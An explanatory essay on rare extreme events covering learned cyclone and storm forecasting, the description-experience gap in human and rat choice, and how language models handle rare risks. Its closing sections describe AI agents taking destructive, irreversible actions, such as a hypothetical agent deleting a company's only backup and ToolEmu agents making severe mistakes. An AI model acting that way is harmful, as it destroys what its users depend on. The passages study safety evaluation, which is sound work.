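### Where a cyclone goes and how strong it gets

Tropical cyclones allow a more direct comparison with the FourCastNet experiment. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts from GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN with those from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 178 cyclones of at least Category 1 strength, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025.

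The learned models predicted where storms would go better than the physics-based ensemble did. FGN gave the storm's actual positions a higher probability for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms from 2025 with enough data to compare, and the operational version of GenCast did so for 78 per cent. For the earlier storms, the figures were 68 per cent for the original GenCast and 58 per cent for FourCastNet 3. FGN and GenCast also placed the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure more accurately.

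However, FGN and GenCast both underestimated peak winds for much of the forecast period in 2025, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10 per cent of the reference on average. The training data may be the cause, because ERA5 also underestimates cyclone winds. Both models had extra training on ECMWF's more detailed starting conditions, but the strengths of their storms remained closer to ERA5's. A network that reproduces its training data accurately can therefore still give too little warning of a danger if those data understate it.

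The models reproduced the tendency of storms with stronger winds to have lower central pressure. The rank correlation between wind and pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, against −0.88 in the reference data. FGN learned this relationship even though its training scored each variable at each place separately. But its training data contained many strong cyclones that showed the relationship, so we can't tell from this result whether FGN would reproduce it for a storm stronger than any of them.

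### Generating storms after withholding the worst

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) presents StormGen, a model that takes the first hours of rain from a storm and generates many ways the rest could unfold, hour by hour. The team developed it on rainfall over south-east Texas from 2015 to 2024. For the main test, they withheld 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017.

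StormGen then received the opening rain of each withheld storm and generated 32 versions of what followed. For a typical storm, about a third of the versions matched both the real duration and the real peak to within a factor of 1.25. This share was not systematically lower for more severe storms.

For Harvey, StormGen started from a single hour of rain and produced 64 versions of the storm, lasting 32 to 96 hours. Over the next 24 hours, the median version dropped 268 mm on two river basins north of central Houston, and one version in ten dropped more than about 460 mm. The amount in the reference data was 168 mm, which was within StormGen's range, but the median was about 60 per cent too high. Tsao and colleagues say that StormGen generally makes storms too long and too wet.

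StormGen had an easier task than FourCastNet, although its result resembles the extrapolation that FourCastNet failed to achieve. The researchers instructed StormGen to generate an extreme storm, without specifying how long or intense the real one had been. FourCastNet had to predict from the weather alone that a storm would become extreme. Given the first hour of an ordinary shower and the same instruction, StormGen might generate a storm like Harvey, but a forecaster needs to tell the two apart. The withheld storms were also extreme in their combination of duration and intensity, so the training data could have included some storms that were as long and others that were as intense. A network that recombines familiar features, as language models do with rare constructions, could then partly reproduce the withheld storms without extrapolating.

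StormGen's test suggests that a network can produce plausible storms beyond its training data when a person specifies that such a storm is coming. This ability is useful for testing flood defences. Tsao and colleagues warn that the model needs calibration before anyone uses it to estimate how often such storms will happen.

The newer studies do not overturn the FourCastNet result, because the networks evaluated on forecasts had still trained on the world's strongest storms and hottest days, and the one study that removed extremes did not test forecasts. They do weaken the broader claim by Zhang and colleagues that learned models fail beyond the record, at least for heat and cold. The most informative next experiment would be to remove strong cyclones from the training data of a model like FGN and see whether its ensemble still gives a Category 5 storm a reasonable probability. Wessel and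 colleagues recommend this type of experiment.

### Combining physics with learning

In a press release carried by Smart Cities Dive (2026), Hassanzadeh said that networks trained on about forty years of weather are unlikely to predict a gray swan reliably if their training data contains none. He and Sun propose linking the networks to physics-based models, which can produce such events from their equations.

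The simplest way to combine learned and physics-based models is to use each for the part of the forecast it does best. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* describes a study of the floods in northern China in July 2023. Pangu-Weather, which had learned large-scale weather patterns from data, predicted the weather around the region, and a detailed physics-based model used this prediction to calculate the rain inside it. The combination gave useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days when the surrounding weather came from a physics-based global model.

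Physics-based models can also supply missing training examples. Zhang and colleagues suggest simulating record-breaking events and adding them to a network's training data. The network would then learn from events that have never happened, but it would also learn any errors in the simulations.

A third approach uses a network to decide which simulations to run. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) combines a learned emulator, a fast imitation of a climate model, with PlaSim, a physics-based climate model. In rare-event sampling, the researcher starts many simulations, pauses them partway, copies those that seem to be heading for an extreme and drops many of the others. The researcher slightly changes the conditions in each copy so that the copies diverge, and uses weights to correct for the copying, as in importance sampling.

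Suppose a heatwave has a probability of 1 in 10,000, so that 1,000 simulations contain 0.1 of them on average. Partway through, the researcher uses the emulator to pick out 100 simulations that together account for 90% of the heatwave's probability. The researcher makes nine copies of each and gives every copy a weight of 1/9, then keeps 100 of the other 900 simulations at random and gives each a weight of 9. The resulting 1,000 simulations contain about 0.8 heatwaves on average, eight times as many as before. Further rounds can raise the number again, and the weighted estimate remains 1 in 10,000 on average.

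All the simulated weather, and therefore the estimated probability, comes from the physics-based model. The emulator is used only to select simulations. If it selects the wrong 100, the estimate becomes noisier but is still correct on average, as with a poor failure predictor in importance sampling. The emulator can therefore be useful even though it can't be trusted to forecast an unprecedented heatwave by itself. An error in the physics-based model would still bias the estimate, however many simulations the researcher ran.

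Another method searches for an extreme event directly. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a differentiable weather model, which lets a computer calculate how any small change in the starting weather would alter the forecast. They wrote a loss function that measures how far the forecast is from the storm they wanted, then used gradient descent to reduce this loss by changing the starting weather rather than the network's weights, as training would.

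Hakim and Agrawal began with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and looked for an outcome like Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the East Coast of the United States in 2012. Small changes to Fiona's starting conditions produced a storm that followed a path like Sandy's. Its central pressure fell more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's, which indicates a stronger storm. They found similar possibilities in four other Atlantic hurricanes.

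This method starts from a real storm and uses the weather model to determine how it develops. The result is only as reliable as the model is under conditions in which nobody has been able to check it. A search for extreme outcomes may also find the starting conditions for which the model is most wrong, especially if the model is learned. Running the same starting conditions through an independent physics-based model would help to detect this. The search also doesn't estimate the probability of the storm it finds. Engineers could use the altered Fiona to test a sea wall, but to decide whether a higher wall is worth building, they would also need to estimate how often such a storm will occur.

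## How animals, people and language models choose when losses are rare

A good estimate of how often storms will come protects a town only if people act on it. How people act on a small probability depends partly on whether they read about it or learned it from experience. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap.

Hertwig and colleagues demonstrated the gap in 2004 with 100 students in Haifa. Half read descriptions of pairs of gambles and chose one from each pair. The other half saw only two buttons, one for each gamble in a pair. They could press either button as often as they liked to see what it paid, then chose one gamble to play for real money.

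One pair offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, losing 3.2 points on average. Of the students who read the odds, 36 per cent took the gamble, compared with 72 per cent of those who sampled. Across all six pairs, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, and in every pair the readers chose as if they gave the rare outcome more weight than the samplers did.

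The researchers suggest that this could lead parents and doctors to disagree. A parent may read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a certain vaccine. A doctor who has given the vaccine 3,000 times may know the same figure, but has an 81 per cent chance of never having seen such a seizure.

### How much weight a stated risk gets

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, describes how people treat stated odds. It replaces each probability p with a decision weight. In a 1992 version, the weight is

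p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.69 for losses. At that value, a 10 per cent chance gets a weight of 17 per cent, so a 10 per cent chance of losing 32 counts like a loss of about 5.4. That explains why most readers preferred to lose 3 for certain.

In the running example, the true risk of 1 in 10,000 would get a weight of about 1 in 580, and a reader would rightly avoid the action. But a risk of 1 in a million would get a weight of about 1 in 14,000. That is above the decision threshold, so the reader would also avoid an action worth taking.

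This extrapolates the formula far below the probabilities Tversky and Kahneman fitted it to, which were all 1 per cent or higher. People may ignore smaller probabilities, as most players of the farm-management game did when they left the rarest hazard uninsured.

### What small samples explain

Hertwig's samplers pressed the buttons a median of 15 times for each pair, and 78 per cent of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. This affected their choices. When the rare outcome was bad, they chose the gamble 92 per cent of the time if they had seen that outcome less often than expected, and 50 per cent of the time otherwise.

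Small samples tend to understate rare outcomes even when every draw is fair. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of a loss, about 392 will see fewer than the expected two losses and 323 will see more. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, about 998 will see no loss. The other two will each see one loss in 20 draws and could overestimate the risk 500-fold.

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig later pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*. They found an average gap of 9.7 percentage points, much smaller than in the original experiment. The gap was about 20 points when one option had a certain result, and it grew as the rare outcome became rarer. It nearly disappeared when both options were risky. The running case has a certain option, since avoiding the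 action always brings 0.

Wulff and his co-authors concluded that small samples were the largest cause. People stopped after a median of 20 draws, and in 36 per cent of cases they had not seen at least one possible outcome. They may stop early partly because small samples make choices look easier. The options' average payoffs differed by about 40 per cent in people's samples, compared with 19 per cent in the descriptions.

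### What remains when people see every outcome

If small samples were the only cause, the gap would disappear once people's experience matched the stated odds. Researchers have tried several ways to bring this about:

| Method | Remaining gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Paying more for good choices, so that people sample more | 13 |
| Requiring a large number of draws | 15 to 20 |
| Requiring many draws from a fixed set that matches the odds | 19 to 23 |
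| Arranging the draws to follow the odds closely | 4 to 26 |
| Describing to one person what another had drawn | 5 to 10 |
| Using only choices where the draws happened to match the odds | 4 |

The average gap is 14.8 points. Most of these studies used pairs with one certain option, for which the usual gap is about 20. This crude comparison suggests that small samples cause only a quarter of the gap, which fits poorly with the conclusion that they are the largest cause.

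That comparison is unreliable because the results vary widely and some methods change the task. For example, if the first person never saw the rare outcome, the second may read a description that offers a choice between "3 for certain" and "0 for certain". Everyone takes the 3, so the gap disappears simply because one option is obviously better.

To avoid such problems, Wulff and colleagues looked at choices where people had sampled freely, or nearly so, and had happened to see outcomes at close to their true rates. A gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data. Small samples therefore don't fully explain the gap, and nobody can yet say reliably how much of it they explain. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar had earlier attributed the gap to sampling error, and Barron and Ursino (2013) tested that view in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*.

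People might also give recent outcomes more weight, which would shrink their effective sample further. Of 21 studies, ten found that recent outcomes mattered more, nine found no difference and two found that early outcomes mattered more.

Another possibility is that people who read a probability and people who sample outcomes have different information, even when the numbers match. *Sample decisions with description and experience* (Klingebiel and Zhu, 2023) distinguishes a stated probability from a frequency in a sample. Someone who has seen 10 losses in 100 draws can't rule out a true rate of 6 or 16 per cent, while someone who reads "10 per cent" has no such doubt, so it may be reasonable to treat the two differently.

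Some of the apparent underweighting of rare gains may be dislike of risk. *When jackpot misleads* (2025) reports that how often people chose an option with a large, rare reward did not depend on its expected value. But dislike of risk can't explain the results for rare losses, where people who sampled the options took more risk than people who read descriptions of them.

When the harm is as rare as in the running case, these further causes affect few people who learn only from experience. Three in four of them never see the harm, so how they would have weighted it doesn't matter.

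### Rats and losses rarer than 1 in 100

Most laboratory studies of choice use outcomes with probabilities above 10 per cent. In *Specific Sensitivity to Rare and Extreme Events*, Degoulet, Willem and colleagues (2024) tested much rarer outcomes. Each of 20 rats made about 6,000 choices by poking its nose into one of four holes. A poke led either to sugar pellets or to a time-out, during which the rat could not earn any.

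At two of the holes, time-outs lasted 6, 12 or 15 seconds. At the other two, they usually lasted 3, 9 or 36 seconds, but very rarely lasted 240. One hole of each type also gave a rare jackpot of 80 pellets, but its usual gains were smaller. For every rat, fewer than 1 choice in 200 led to an extreme outcome.

The first three time-outs had probabilities of 50, 40 and 10 per cent. Without the extreme loss, the average time-out was therefore 9.3 seconds at the protected holes and 8.7 at the others. A rat that chose protection waited an extra 0.6 seconds per time-out on average to avoid a rare 240-second one, which reduces its total waiting time if more than about 0.3 per cent of time-outs are extreme.

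Thirteen rats almost completely avoided the holes that could give an extreme loss, but pursued jackpots only some of the time. Five others split most of their choices between a hole that offered jackpots without the risk of an extreme loss and one that carried that risk but offered no jackpots. Of the last two, one mostly sought jackpots and the other did little to avoid extreme losses. The rats became slightly more cautious over the ten choices after an extreme loss, while jackpots had no clear effect.

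The researchers then compared models of how the rats chose. In standard Q-learning, an animal keeps a running average for each option and updates it after every outcome:

new average = old average + α × (outcome − old average),

where α is the learning rate. If α is 0.1 and the average time-out is 9 seconds, one time-out of 240 raises the average to about 32. After 20 more ordinary time-outs, it is back below 12. Such an animal would first overreact and then forget.

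The researchers' model adds two fixed terms to an option's value, one if the option can produce a jackpot and one if it can produce an extreme loss. Models with these separate weights fitted best for 17 of the 20 rats. For 11 of the 13 rats that avoided extreme losses, the best-fitting model left extreme outcomes out of the running averages. This would be a sensible way to learn, since a single extreme value can distort an average but still be worth remembering.

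### Whether the rats were born cautious

The experiment did not test whether this caution is innate. Every rat met both kinds of extreme event at least four times during training, so all of them could have learned to be cautious from experience. A rat could not inherit knowledge of which hole in a laboratory box leads to a long wait. At most, the rats could have inherited a way of learning in which a few very large losses have a lasting effect on choices, much as Garcia and Koelling's rats readily learned to associate a taste with illness. To test that, researchers would have to compare animals with different ancestries or early lives, but these rats were all adult males of one strain with much the same training.

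The rats may also not have been avoiding the extreme losses at all. Before the experiment, the researchers found out which holes each rat preferred, then assigned its two favourites to the options without extreme losses. A rat that kept to its favourite holes would therefore appear to be avoiding extreme losses. A reviewer of *Specific Sensitivity to Rare and Extreme Events*, in comments the journal eLife published alongside the paper, pointed out that many rats made about 90 per cent of their choices at these two holes.

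Degoulet and colleagues reply that the rats used several holes, so a preference for one location can't be the main explanation. They also report that a typical rat changed about 30 per cent of its choices between training and the final sessions. This shows some flexibility, but a partial habit could still explain much of the result.

The reviewer's other main objection is that the rats might have disliked the 36-second time-outs, or variable waits in general. The 36-second time-outs happened much more often than the 240-second ones and only at the same two holes. The model can't distinguish these explanations, because its extra term applies to a hole whatever the rats' reason for avoiding it. The journal's editors called the evidence for a specific sensitivity to rare and extreme events "incomplete".

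A better experiment would assign the holes at random and, for half the rats, replace the 240-second time-out with an ordinary one. If both groups still avoided the same options, the extreme loss could not be the reason.

### Language models that follow the last outcome

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave people and language models the same repeated choice. One option always gave 0 points. The other gave 1 point with probability 0.9 and lost 10 otherwise, for an average loss of 0.1. Each player chose 100 times without knowing the odds and saw the results of both options after every choice. A player who avoided the gamble therefore kept learning about it, which rules out the hot stove effect.

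People took the losing gamble 71 per cent of the time. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash took it 74 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the model and how it received its history. In a reversed version, where the gamble usually lost 1 but occasionally won 10, most players avoided it even though it was the better option.

The losing gamble was hard to identify from experience. After 100 rounds, it still has a 45 per cent chance of being ahead, and a player who always picked the option with the better average so far would take it about half the time. Taking it occasionally therefore doesn't indicate poor learning, but the players took it more often than their experience justified.

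The models did so because they mostly chose whichever option had done better in the previous round. Averaged over four tasks, their choices matched this rule 78 to 91 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for people. After a loss of 10, the models nearly always avoided the gamble for one round and then went back to it. They did this even when every prompt contained a complete record of earlier rounds, from which they could have calculated an average.

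People who had just avoided the gamble were more likely to take it next time if it had lost. They took it in 58 per cent of cases after it lost 10, compared with 48 per cent after it won. People were least wary of the gamble three rounds after a loss, and then became warier. Horowitz and Plonsky think people were looking for patterns in the outcomes, such as losses that don't come close together. The outcomes had no patterns, but where dangers do follow patterns, this habit would be more useful than following the last outcome.

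In the running example, a learner that follows the last outcome takes the action every time until the harm happens, skips the action once, and then resumes taking it. It learns almost nothing, no matter how many harms it experiences.

We can infer little about current models from these results, because both models tested date from 2024 and had to answer with a single letter, which left them no room to work out an average before choosing. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion. But doing well on standard psychological tasks, whose outcomes mostly have probabilities above 10 per cent, would not show that a model can handle much rarer losses.

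A model might also be cautious only because it imitates people. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes a way to check this. The researchers told models how people had responded to a series of lotteries based on a coin toss. In one version, about 60 per cent had accepted the first lottery and almost nobody the last. In the other, almost everyone had accepted the first and about 40 per cent the last. A model that weighs the payoffs should choose much the same lotteries in both versions, while one that imitates people should choose differently. The distinction matters because imitation can protect a model only from dangers that people already avoid.

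### Whether models act on dangers they can describe

Suppose an AI agent deletes a company's only backup. It may have lacked the information that the deletion was permanent, underestimated the chance that anyone would need the files, or estimated the risk correctly and deleted them anyway. More training text could help with the first problem but might not help with the last.

Some benchmarks mainly test for missing knowledge. Google DeepMind's 2025 ASIMOV benchmark includes questions about robots and household dangers based on hospital injury reports. Its successor, ASIMOV-2.0, uses images and videos made from accounts of injuries to test whether models notice the danger and when they would intervene. Injury reports are a good source of dangers that a designer might not think of, but like other accident reports, they give a model little basis for estimating how probable the injuries are.

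Checking a model's forecasts of 1 in 10,000 against events takes about a million forecasts, as with any risk of that size. It is quicker to ask the model about risks with published rates and measure how many times too high or too low its answers are. The Brier score is less useful here because such errors barely change it. Reporting bias in the training text could make some answers wrong by a large factor.

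A tester can also check whether a model's answers agree with each other. If a model's estimate of the risk of a disabling injury is 1 in 100,000 per car trip, its estimate for 40,000 similar trips should be about 33 per cent. If it is 5 per cent, the tester can tell that at least one estimate is wrong without knowing the true rate. In 2024, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Tom Griffiths found that language models' probability judgements often broke the rules of probability in ways that resembled people's mistakes.

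*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) comes closer to separating a wrong probability estimate from a failure to act on a correct one. The researchers offered each model a series of nine contracts to solve programming tasks. Before deciding whether to accept a contract, the model stated how confident it was that it would succeed. It gained $1 if it accepted and succeeded, and lost $1 if it accepted and failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them, which meant accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

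The models were generally overconfident, but their decisions were roughly reasonable given the confidence they stated. A model that thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of success should accept, even if its real chance is 50 per cent. The main problem here was therefore the models' estimates of their chances. Only some models became more cautious after failures. Failures this common give a model plenty of evidence to correct its estimate, but a rare disaster would not.

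Other models have failed to act on correct reasoning. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Thomas Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2, an older open model, to choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The model first had to calculate a score for each option, with a bonus for options it had tried less often. About 87 per cent of its calculations were correct. Even after a correct calculation, it chose the option with the highest score only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it chose the one with the best payoffs so far. A model that can explain why an action is dangerous might similarly take it, but this experiment tested exploration rather than caution.

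Tests of agents that use tools come closer to situations where harm is irreversible. In 2023 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues built ToolEmu, in which one language model simulates tools such as a computer terminal or a bank account, so an agent can make serious mistakes without real damage. Across 144 test cases, even the safest agent made potentially severe mistakes 23.9 per cent of the time, according to an automatic evaluator. Many instructions left out important information, so the agent had to notice the danger or ask before acting.

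A failure in such a test could have any of the three causes. To tell them apart, a tester could ask the same model in a separate conversation what might go wrong and how likely it is, then compare its answers with what it did in the test. The agents in that study are very old, and newer ones may do much better. But by the rule of three, even an agent that passed all 144 cases could still fail in about 2 per cent of similar ones.
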